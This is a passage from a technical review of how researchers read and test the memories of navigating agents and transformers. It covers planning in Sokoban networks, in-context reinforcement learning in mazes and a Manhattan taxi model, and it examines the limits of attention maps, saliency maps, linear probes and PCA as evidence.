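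The labels could therefore occur to someone other than their inventors. But Chung was also an author of the original study, and the language models behind the teams came out after it was published. The models may have learned about the study in training, even though they had no internet access during the experiment. The other systems used some of the same models and scored low, which suggests that recall alone was not enough.

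### A board that suits the network

Plans of this kind are especially easy to find in Sokoban. The game and the memory use matching grids, so a researcher who wants to change the plan for a square knows roughly which cell to edit. A box moves only to a neighbouring square, which is also as far as a 3-by-3 filter can pass information in one update. Boxes and targets are also obvious starting points for a search.

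Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a Sokoban network with no recurrent memory. They also have preliminary probe results from a small version of Pac-Man. The findings therefore depend less on one network and one game, but all of them come from grid worlds.

The robot that Janny and colleagues studied has a flat memory and moves continuously. Probes found hints of short plans in that memory too, but it has no cell for a particular doorway where a researcher could add an arrow. The researcher would first have to find how the memory represents that doorway and check that the representation stays the same when the robot turns. Taufeeque and colleagues also caution that a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different planning method.

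## Transformers: attention over stored experience in mazes

The Sokoban agents keep their plans in a grid that matches the board. A transformer's memory is a list with one entry for each past step, in order, which the network reads using attention. If the agent visits the same corner twice, the list holds two entries for it, perhaps hundreds of steps apart, and nothing in the list's layout connects them.

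A transformer also repeats the lookup in several layers. In each layer, every entry queries the entries before it and adds the result to its own content. An entry starts as a record of one step, but by the second layer it can also contain information from earlier steps. It can't take in anything from later steps, because attention in these models only runs backwards.

### Acting in an unfamiliar maze

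Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, gave a three-layer transformer the record of an exploratory walk through a new maze and had it choose actions in that maze. Each entry in the record contains the place where a step began, the action, the place where the step ended and any reward. A final entry, the query, contains only the agent's current place. The model's weights do not change throughout.

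The model learns to turn a record of steps and rewards into good actions, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. It was trained with supervised learning, not reward, to reproduce the optimal action it was given for each query, so it is only indirect evidence about what EgoMap and other agents trained by reward store.

Fang and Rajan used two kinds of maze. The grid mazes are open areas of 5 by 5 places, one of which holds a reward. The tree mazes start at a root and fork at each level, with up to 127 places on seven levels and a reward at the end of one branch. In both, the model receives each place as a code of 10 numbers. The codes are new in every maze, so the model can't recognise a place from training.

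In new grids, the model did almost as well as possible once the record included one visit to the reward. It also took shortcuts when Fang and Rajan gave it records of a roundabout route to the reward and started it at the beginning of that route. It took a shortest path in over 60 per cent of tests, often through places missing from the record. The rate expected by chance was 2 per cent.

These tests covered only two combinations of start, goal and route, each with 100 sets of codes. All the training grids also had the same 5-by-5 layout, which the weights can hold, so the record only has to supply which code belongs to which place. Even the code of an unseen place gives a clue, because neighbouring places have similar codes. The shortcuts are good evidence that the model can fit new experience into a familiar layout, but they don't show that it could work out the layout of an unknown space.

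### A grid that appears with experience

In EgoMap's PCA pictures, the design of the map fixes where each cell appears, and the features determine its colour. In Fang and Rajan's pictures, the features determine position instead. Each dot stands for a place in the maze, coloured by its true location and plotted along the two directions in which the features vary most. To get the features, the researchers entered each place as the query and took the query's 512 numbers at each layer.

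The dots formed no pattern when the record held one step, but they formed a recognisable grid when it held 250. In a numerical comparison, the second layer matched the true layout best. In tree mazes, the dots formed a rough branching pattern. The features of the same grid place also became more alike across mazes with completely different codes, so a single probe can locate places in all of them.

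Neighbouring places have similar codes, so the input already contains some information about the layout. This similarity can't explain the change between one step and 250, although it may have made the grid easier to learn. When the researchers removed the similarity in tree mazes, a branching pattern still appeared, but less clearly.

A very simple process can also produce a grid in such a picture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B random walks over a 4-by-4 grid of unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird". As the walks got longer, the PCA picture of the words turned into the grid, and the model got better at predicting which words could come next. They concluded that the model reorganises its features in a way that lets it do the task.

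Arditi offers a simpler explanation in ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours on the grid, and parts of the network mix each word's features with those of the word before. To see what mixing alone would do, Arditi gave each word $i$ a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

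$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors showed no pattern in a PCA plot, but they formed a clear grid after this one step. Arditi then switched off 32 attention heads (separate lookups within a layer) in the language model itself. These heads look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained.

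Mixing may not be the full explanation. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, copied features from a run on a grid of words into a run on a ring of words. The model then favoured neighbours from the grid, including pairs that never occurred in the ring's text. This evidence is limited because they copied late-layer features from the last position in the text, which may already have contained the first run's prediction. In a better test, they added a single direction that separates grids from rings in general. This moved the model's preference about 45 per cent of the way from ring to grid, while random directions had almost no effect.

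Even if a model encodes the layout, it may not be able to use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a random walk followed by examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two places further down. On 4-by-4 grids, the models got about 40 per cent right, although their features encoded the grid. Some got over 75 per cent right when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

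Each of Fang and Rajan's entries contains two neighbouring places, unless the walker didn't move. Averaging the entries for one place would therefore mix in its neighbours, much as in Arditi's calculation. We can't tell from Fang and Rajan's PCA pictures whether the model uses the layout to choose actions.

### Blocking entries along the route

An agent that plans a route at the moment of decision has to retrieve the steps that connect its current place to the goal. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of this with integrated gradients, a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to an output. They compared the real record $x$ with a baseline $x'$ in which all the actions were blank, moving from one to the other in 20 small steps. The contribution of input number $i$ is

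$$c_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, dt,$$

where $F$ is the model's score for the best action. Entries near the agent and near the goal contributed strongly. Those along the route between them contributed little or nothing.

The baseline differs from the real record only in its actions, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for everything else. An entry that matters because it connects two places could therefore receive no attribution.

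The researchers also masked attention. They blocked the query in one layer from reading any entry that involved a chosen place, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting the best action. Blocking places in the middle of the route made little difference in either kind of maze. In grids, blocking places near the agent or the goal made the predictions worse, but only when the masking was in the second layer.

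The tree mazes provide better evidence against planning than the grids. An open grid usually has several equally short routes to the goal, so a planner that lost one place could go around it. A tree has only one route between any two places, so losing a place in the middle should leave a gap in the plan.

Still, the researchers blocked only one place in one layer at a time, so the missing information could have reached the query in a different layer, or through a neighbouring entry that had already incorporated it. The results are evidence against the model going through the route step by step when it has to act, but they don't show whether it connected the steps earlier, while processing the record.

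The small number of layers may also be part of the explanation, because three layers give the query only three rounds of lookups, too few to follow a long route one step at a time. It is probably not the whole explanation, since a six-layer version showed the same pattern of contributions in tree mazes.

Fang and Rajan also checked whether the model estimates each place's value, a number that shrinks with distance from the reward. In grids, probes could predict this value from the query, but they did better when distance was measured in a straight line than when it was measured in moves, which is what matters to an agent that can't move diagonally. In tree mazes, the predictions were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. The model therefore doesn't seem to use a standard value-based method. This finding is about what training produced rather than what transformers can compute,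 since *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a transformer can carry out some standard reinforcement-learning updates in context.

### Angles in grids

Fang and Rajan infer that the grid model works out where the agent and the goal are, calculates the angle between them and moves in roughly that direction. If the agent is at $(x_a, y_a)$ and the goal at $(x_g, y_g)$, the angle is

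$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y_g - y_a, \; x_g - x_a).$$

For an agent at (1, 1) and a goal at (4, 3), this gives an angle of about 34 degrees above the horizontal, so the agent should move right. The calculation needs no information about the places in between.

Linear probes support this account. By the second layer, they could predict the angle accurately and the agent's position with an average error of less than one square. The masking results also fit, since the second layer relies on entries near the agent and the goal, the two places that determine the angle.

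This strategy works because the grids have no inner walls. An agent that only followed the angle would walk into a wall in its path, whereas a planner would look for a way around it. Fang and Rajan don't report testing the agent in grids with inner walls, or changing the angle inside the model to see whether the agent sets off in a different direction.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did make that kind of change in another model, a 48-layer transformer that had learned to predict the next turn in simulated taxi rides along random walks through Manhattan. They found a "goal compass", a pair of directions in the model's features that together represent the bearing of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves with a median error of 18 degrees. Removing the compass cut the share of distant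 destinations reached from 94 to 23 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of the moves were still legal. The taxi model therefore uses a stored direction to the goal, which makes Fang and Rajan's account of their own model more plausible.

### Tags in trees

In tree mazes, the best action is nearly always to go back towards the root. In a full tree of 127 places, only the six on the way from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. A model that always headed for the root would choose correctly in about 95 per cent of places without ever finding the reward.

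Fang and Rajan infer that the model tags the entries on this critical path. To choose an action, it searches for tagged entries that involve the agent's current location. If it finds one, the agent takes the left or right turn recorded in that entry. Otherwise, the agent moves toward the root.

To test this, the researchers restricted the query in the last layer to entries involving the current place, and the model's output stayed the same. The output also stayed the same when they allowed only entries on the critical path, but it got worse when they allowed only entries off the path. This is good evidence that the last layer depends on information from the entries on the path.

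Probes could also predict from an entry's content whether it was on the path. Accuracy improved in earlier layers for entries very close to the goal or very far from it, and in later layers for those in between. One would expect this pattern if the tags spread along the path as entries attend to one another.

But the tags could spread only through the steps in between, and integrated gradients gave those steps almost no credit. This may be because the method gave credit only for recorded actions, while tagging a path depends mostly on which places connect. Blanking out the places as well would show whether this is right.

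An older agent, which did learn from reward, shows a similar spread from the goal. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) describes this agent, which attaches the current goal to every stored step and then applies the same attention operation to the whole list several times. In neighbourhoods made from Google Street View images, it reached 28.7 goals per episode, compared with at most 14.5 for earlier agents with a similar store of past steps and 10.0 for an LSTM.

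Ritter and colleagues froze this agent and trained probes to predict the distance from any place to the goal. After one round of attention, the probes were accurate only for places near the goal. With each further round, they became accurate for places farther away. Ritter and colleagues compare this to value iteration, a standard planning method that works outwards from the goal.

The agent's design encourages this result. The network receives the agent's current location only after the rounds of attention, so those rounds must compute something useful from any location. The probes don't show that the agent used these distances. In a separate comparison, though, agents trained with fewer rounds performed worse, so the repeated attention helped.

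### What an entry contains

In a tree maze, an entry from step 40 might record a move from place A up to its parent B, with no reward. Someone labelling the memory would write "step 40, A, moved up". By the last layer, a probe may also be able to decode from this entry that A is on the path to the reward. It can also predict the action that would undo the move, such as "go left" to return from B to A.

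In the first layer, the query reads only the raw record, so the labels in an attention heat map are accurate. In later layers, the heat map shows which entries the query reads, but finding out what they contain requires a probe. For example, if the agent is at B and step 40 is bright, the model may be retrieving an instruction to go left, even though step 40 is labeled as a move up. The same happens in grids, where entries come to contain the positions of places and their angles to the goal.

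Because attention runs only backwards, an entry from before the first reward can't contain the reward's location. Yet Fang and Rajan found that the grid model did just as well from places that appeared only before the first reward as from places that appeared only afterwards. The model therefore can't have depended solely on computed results stored after the reward, and it probably does some of the computation when the query arrives.

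Computed results also complicate the masking experiments. Blocking every entry that involves a place removes any results stored in those entries but leaves any information about the place that has spread to other entries. A more precise method is to keep the entries and remove one kind of content from them.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the taxi model works out its location from the list of past moves or from positions it has already computed. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, they removed either the moves or the computed positions from the past entries, then tried to decode the current intersection from the newest entry.

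| What remained in the past entries | Current intersection decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 99.8% |
| Positions, with moves removed | 99.0% |
| Moves, with all positions removed | 14.8% |
| Moves and the latest position | 60.0% |
| Moves and the last six positions | 91.7% |
| Moves and the last 20 positions | 99.2% |

The model hardly needs the past moves once it has computed the positions. It seems to update a running estimate, much as a recurrent network would, but it draws on several earlier estimates instead of one. As a control, Beckmann and colleagues removed an equally large, randomly chosen part of the content, and accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent.

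### Map-like and path-dependent models

Whether a transformer stores positions in this way may depend on its training. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained 12-layer language models on text about 4-by-4 grids. Each place has a random two-letter name, and a walk is written like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The Foraging Model learned to continue random walks. Two other models learned to output a shortest path between two places in a given walk. The first was trained on walks that visited all 16 places exactly once. The second started with the first model's weights and was trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

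The main experiment uses loops. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next place must be "aa", because the four moves cancel out. At the input to a chosen layer, the researchers set the content of every direction entry except the last to zero. They left the place names unchanged.

When they did this in the early layers, the Foraging Model's accuracy on loops of 4 to 12 moves was close to zero. When they did it at layer 8 or later, accuracy was 100 per cent, so the information about past moves must already have passed into the entries they left alone. Consistent with this, the $R^2$ of a linear probe for each place's coordinates (1 means perfect prediction) rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8.

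Loops of two moves needed much less processing, with accuracy already at 65 per cent at layer 1 and 100 per cent at layer 2. Going one step out and back requires only a rule for reversing the last move, and several attention heads in the first layer look up the place that the rule needs.

In the shortest-path models, by contrast, accuracy recovered gradually as Baumgartner and colleagues removed the directions at later and later layers. They conclude that these models keep depending on the list of past moves, whereas the Foraging Model builds an internal map that is sufficient by itself.

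This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training goal, because the tests and other parts of the training also differed. The Foraging Model had to close a loop, but the other models had to produce a whole shortest path, so the difference in results could come partly from the tests. The Foraging Model also learned from every step of its 120-step walks, while the others learned only from their answers, which averaged about four places. The second shortest-path model may have kept its strategy simply because it started with the first one's weights. The authors say they haven't explained why the shortest-path models fail.

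Those models did fail easily. The one trained on complete walks solved every test of the kind it had trained on, but none with walks of a different length. The Foraging Model predicted valid next steps 98.3 per cent of the time on 5-by-5 grids, larger than any in its training, though predicting a valid next step is easier than finding a shortest path.

Beckmann and colleagues found a similar difference on a much larger map. They compared two models of the same size, one trained on random walks through Manhattan and the other on slightly noisy shortest routes. They could decode 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy in the random-walk model, but only 17.1 per cent in the shortest-route model. When they repeatedly forced the taxi off course, the random-walk model still reached the destination in 63.1 per cent of rides, against 0.2 per cent for the shortest-route model.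 The shortest-route model did have a working goal compass, so it had learned which way to head but not much of the street map.

### Places grouped by affordance

In the last two layers of the Foraging Model, the PCA plot changes from a grid to groups of places that allow the same moves. The four central places, where every direction is open, merge into one group. Each corner stays separate because it allows a different pair of moves. Probing for position and probing for available moves could therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same memory, depending on the layer.

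The taxi model has similar groups. Its 4,516 intersections fall into 104 sets according to which moves are legal, and 91 per cent of them have features closer to their own set's average than to any other set's. Unlike Baumgartner and colleagues, Beckmann and colleagues also changed the model's features to represent a different intersection, one next to the destination. The model's next move was the right one from that intersection in 93 per cent of 200 tests, compared with 8 per cent when they used the features of random intersections.

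The grouping makes some errors harmless. Late in a long ride, the model sometimes confuses its current intersection with another. If both allow the same moves, its next turn is still legal, and recent positions in memory usually let it correct the mistake. If they share few moves, it may predict a turn that doesn't exist. Checking only whether the taxi stayed on real streets would miss the harmless errors, but a probe for the current intersection would reveal them.

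## When a readable memory is weak evidence of reasoning

Beckmann and colleagues could identify what the taxi model uses because they changed one stored fact and predicted the model's next move. Few of the other agents have had such a specific test. The table shows what researchers drew or decoded from each memory, what they compared it with, and whether they changed the trained agent to test what it uses. The last column shows whether there is good evidence that the information is stored, decodable, retrieved or used.

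| Agent | Drawn or decoded | Control | Test of use | Well-supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Map | Attention weights at a few moments | None reported | None | Stored, retrieved |
| EgoMap | PCA pictures and attention weights from two episodes | None reported | None after training | Stored, probably retrieved |
| Blind agents | Floor plans, past positions, collisions | Untrained and empty memories | Limited how far back the memory reached | Stored, decodable; memory used as a whole |
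| iSEE agents | Reachable places, target visibility | Untrained networks | Masked selected units | Decodable; target visibility probably used |
| Wheeled robot | Nearby free space, future positions | None reported for an untrained network | Cleared the whole memory | Decodable; memory probably used as a whole |
| Sokoban agents | Planned moves for each square | Raw board, random vectors | Inserted different plans | All four |
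| Maze transformer | Positions, angles, tags on the path | Record of a single step | Blocked attention to chosen entries | Decodable, retrieved |
| Taxi model | Intersections, direction of the destination | Random content, random intersections | Changed the position and the direction | All four |

Neural Map and EgoMap have the memories that are easiest to look at, but the weakest evidence about how agents use them. Researchers in other areas have measured how often a readable picture supports a wrong conclusion, mostly in networks without spatial memory. Some of their results apply to maps better than others.

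### Attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that answer questions about a text. A bidirectional LSTM turns each word into a vector, and an attention read then takes a weighted average of the vectors. People often highlight the words with the highest weights as the reason for the answer. Jain and Wallace argued that if those words do explain the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

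Neither was consistently true. For film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the ranking by how sensitive the output was to each word. On this scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average correlation was about 0.65.

They also searched, for each text, for weights $\alpha'$ as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ that left the output $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged:

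$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\alpha') - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for weights that don't overlap. The search often got close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights picked out "waste" and the altered ones picked out "was", but the network's output was the same. The main exception was a medical task in which a few words, when present, were enough to determine the diagnosis. In that task, changing the weights changed the answer.

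Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM is responsible, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. The vector for "was" may already contain the verdict on the film. Entries in the later layers of a transformer have the same problem. Each cell in EgoMap mostly contains features of whatever is at that location, so EgoMap is closer to the simpler network, and the finding is a weaker objection to its heat maps.

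In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained network had produced the altered weights. The average film review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights while keeping only one number constant. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first checks whether each task needs attention. Networks trained with equal weights on every word sorted news articles almost as accurately, with an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964. The paper drops such tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". EgoMap's Find and Return task might fail the same check, because agents trained without an attention read scored almost as well.

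Next, they gave attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
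| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row is a complete network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to give the same answers as the original with different attention. Its weights were much worse guides than the original's on three of the four tasks, so the original weights were not arbitrary. But on long film reviews, one adversary matched the original's accuracy even though its attention diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful account of a decision.

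The two papers partly test different claims. The simple network's scores show that attention tends to select useful words, while the altered weights show that the answer may not depend on which words it selects. A heat map that highlights the right object can therefore be good evidence that an agent retrieved relevant information but poor evidence that it used that information.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and that the effective part of the weights has a causal role in tasks that depend on context. A physics paper, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), describes a consensus that attention maps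 provide at least one explanation. However, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) considers raw attention unreliable as a causal explanation, although people still use it widely for debugging.

Some researchers who use attention now also test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, then deletes the sentences that receive the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) moves 16 to 24 per cent of the attention weight and checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

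*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to an expert, from faithful ones, which identify what the model actually uses. It describes earlier studies in which researchers removed attention heads and found that some with high weights were among the least important. EgoMap's bright cell on the blue sphere is plausible, but nobody has reported testing whether it is faithful.

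### An agent with only one route from image to action

Another response is to design the agent so that attention can't be bypassed. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes such an agent for Atari video games. A vision network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. The policy's LSTM sends four queries to this grid and gets back four weighted averages. Anything in the current image that affects the action has to pass through these averages.

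This didn't make the agent worse at most games. Its median score over 57 games was 407 per cent of a human reference score, compared with 284 per cent for a feedforward agent without the bottleneck.

Mott and colleagues tested the heat maps by adding a fish to the picture in the game Seaquest, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the picture. The agent then turned back and fired again. An agent without attention might have done the same, but this agent's response must have gone through the attention read, which makes the bright spot on the fish much better evidence.

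In four games, they also set every attention weight below 10 per cent of the highest one to zero while the agent played, and scaled up the rest. Scores did not fall, so the agent wasn't relying on information from the dark parts of the heat map.

The same test would be useful on EgoMap. In the earlier example of a single matching cell at temperature 5, each other cell gets less than 1 per cent of the matching cell's weight, but together they supply 79 per cent of the result. Removing them would change the result a great deal, so an unchanged score would suggest that the background doesn't matter, though it could also mean that the agent ignores the attention read. At temperature 1, every other cell has 37 per cent of the highest weight, so the test would remove nothing.

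Even with a bottleneck, the location of a bright spot on an attention map can mislead readers about where the agent's information came from. Mott and colleagues' vision network has a recurrent memory that mixes neighbouring cells over time, so a cell may contain information from elsewhere on the screen or from earlier images. The policy's LSTM also retains information from earlier reads. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may give an incomplete account, but they still describe attention along the corridors in Ms. Pac-Man as the agent scanning possible future paths. The bottleneck makes it likely that the agent uses information from those corridors, but not that it compares routes.

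### Turning stories into tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use pictures like these to describe an agent's behaviour. They studied saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the screen affects a game-playing agent's output, and counted attention heat maps as one type.

In a survey of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps to support claims about an agent, with 46 such claims in all. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims came with any further experiment, and none of the nine claims based on attention did.

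Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each explanation drawn from a saliency map in three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result. They did this for three explanations of agents trained on the games Breakout and Amidar, then tested the explanations by changing the state of the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows, and the saliency map was bright around this gap. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular claim that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels by moving the brick pattern sideways, so that the tunnel moved with it. The bright patch got weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. When they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, the saliency map did not show a mirrored patch.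 The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The test measured saliency, not where the ball went, so it doesn't rule out that the agent sometimes aims at tunnels.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, over 50 runs each. The agent earned less reward, especially when the number varied at random or kept returning to zero, so it did respond to the score. But the saliency maps looked much the same in every condition, whether the agent played well or badly. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.27.

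**Watching nearby enemies.** In Amidar, the brightness of enemies in the pictures was barely related to their distance from the player, although people saw them getting brighter as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

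These results come from one type of agent and two games, and Atrey and colleagues chose the explanations by watching for striking behaviour, so we can't estimate from them what share of the 46 claims is wrong. But they show that a plausible explanation can fail in different ways, and that a quick count is sometimes enough to reveal the failure.

EgoMap's explanation has the same form. It infers from the sphere's bright cell that the agent has learned to retrieve the next item's location and therefore walks there. Mirroring the maze would be an easy test. If the explanation is right, the bright cell should appear at the mirrored location and the agent should take roughly the mirrored route. The researcher would need to start each mirrored episode from the beginning, because Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would work badly on recurrent agents, which remember what came before.

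### Position in networks that never learned to navigate

Being able to decode an agent's position with a probe is weak evidence that the agent has learned something about space. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love also decoded position from networks that had never navigated, including some with no training at all.

Researchers have found neurons in animals that fire at a particular place, near a border or when the head points in a particular direction, and many regard these as the parts of an internal map. Luo and colleagues challenged this interpretation by asking whether such cells could appear in a system with no spatial purpose.

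In one study, researchers placed a camera at 289 points on a square grid in a virtual laboratory and took 24 pictures at each point, one every 15 degrees. They fed these 6,936 pictures to networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. Linear probes learned to predict the camera's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. Trained on pictures from only 30 per cent of the points, the probes did far better at the remaining points than random guessing or always guessing the middle. This held for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for versions with random weights.

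Many units in the networks also met the standard criteria for place, border or head-direction cells. When Luo and colleagues removed the units with the strongest spatial patterns and retrained the probes, accuracy hardly changed. Removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. The information was spread widely across the network rather than concentrated in the units that looked most spatial.

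Moving the camera slightly changes the picture only slightly, so pictures from neighbouring points are similar. Even random filters preserve some of that similarity, and a linear probe can use it to estimate positions between its training points.

Two of the three reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* thought its conclusion was too strong, while the third found its claims convincingly supported. One critic noted that spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, which a network that only processes pictures can't explain. The other said that, besides showing that a simple alternative exists, the paper would have to show that brain recordings look no better than that alternative. This reviewer also called linear decoding from many units a weak test of spatial information, and said the proper test would be to have a network navigate and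 then disable its spatial units. Luo and colleagues replied that they meant the networks as a null model that claims about special cells should have to beat, not as a model of the brain.

The objection is convincing for brains. The null model is more useful for artificial agents, because a researcher can give an untrained copy of the same network the same observations and compare the two directly. The blind agents passed such a comparison, since their trained memories helped a second agent and untrained memories did not. The removal experiment is less informative about agents, because it shows that a new probe can work without certain units, but the agent's policy was trained with those units and may still need them.

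The point about darkness also suggests a test for agents with cameras. A researcher could blank the camera partway through an episode and keep decoding the agent's position as it walks on. If the probe still worked 50 steps later, the position couldn't be coming from the current picture. (The agent might still be working it out from other sensors, so these would need a control too.)

### Random labels for probes

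Probing an untrained network shows how much information comes from the inputs and the network's design. The probe can also learn part of the task itself, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's features. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label in every sentence. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can only memorise them word by word.

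A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels but 92.8 per cent on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels.

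Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the model's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second.

The control applies directly to affordances. Suppose a probe decodes "fourth in the order" from the blue sphere's cell in EgoMap's map. The order is the same in every maze, so the probe could memorise that blue spheres are fourth. With only six kinds of item, it could memorise a random order equally well, so its selectivity would be close to zero even if the agent encoded the order. The task would need many different-looking items at each place in the order, with some held out to test the probe.

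Random labels are less useful when a probe decodes the floor plan of an unfamiliar building, because it can't memorise labels for places it has never seen. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a variant that would work better, shuffling the labels between whole sequences so that each sequence gets a realistic set of labels from another. In a task with two equally likely answers, probes on the shuffled labels stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, while the real probes were almost perfect. For an agent, the equivalent would be to pair each memory with the floor plan of a different building. Anything the decoder still got right would come from what it had learned about typical buildings.

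A probe can also score well by picking up on timing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies language models that write out their reasoning. It uses probes to predict which of the models' internal states will help to solve a task when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states from the same point in the text. All 50 of its main probes beat this control. A probe for "has collected item three" needs a similar check, because an agent late in an episode has usually collected more items.

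*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the features identify each word clearly, they also make the random labels easier to learn. In the paper, a method that seemed highly selective by other measures scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which should have made it the least selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels using the features, which gives a worse score to a probe that needs a lot of effort or training data.

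### What a PCA picture leaves out

The colours in EgoMap's PCA pictures may not show the features that matter most to the agent. Lampinen and colleagues have tested for this kind of mismatch in small networks whose tasks they designed, so they knew exactly which features each network needed.

*Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both features were equally important to the task, but in the layer just before the output, the easy one accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

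A network can use a low-variance feature. If one feature has ten times the variance of another, its values are spread only about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as widely, and the next layer can compensate by giving the lower-variance feature weights 3.2 times as large. PCA ranks features by variance alone, so its ranking doesn't reflect those weights.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the hard feature was whether a sum was odd or even. It dropped to the fourth principal component when the network also had to report two easy features, and to the fifth or sixth with three or four easy features. A picture showing the first three components as colours would not have shown the hard feature, although the network computed it correctly.

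An easy feature for an agent might be that something is blue or is a wall. Whether the agent may collect an item now is a harder feature, because it depends on both the item and the agent's progress. Even if EgoMap's flat memory contains that combination, a PCA plot of the memory could easily leave it out. The features most relevant to affordances may therefore be the least likely to appear in the plot.

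The bias also affects how to interpret a change in a PCA plot. In the last layers of Baumgartner and colleagues' Foraging Model, the plot changes from a grid into groups of places with the same available moves. The model may have moved position to a smaller component rather than discarded it, which a probe on those layers could test.

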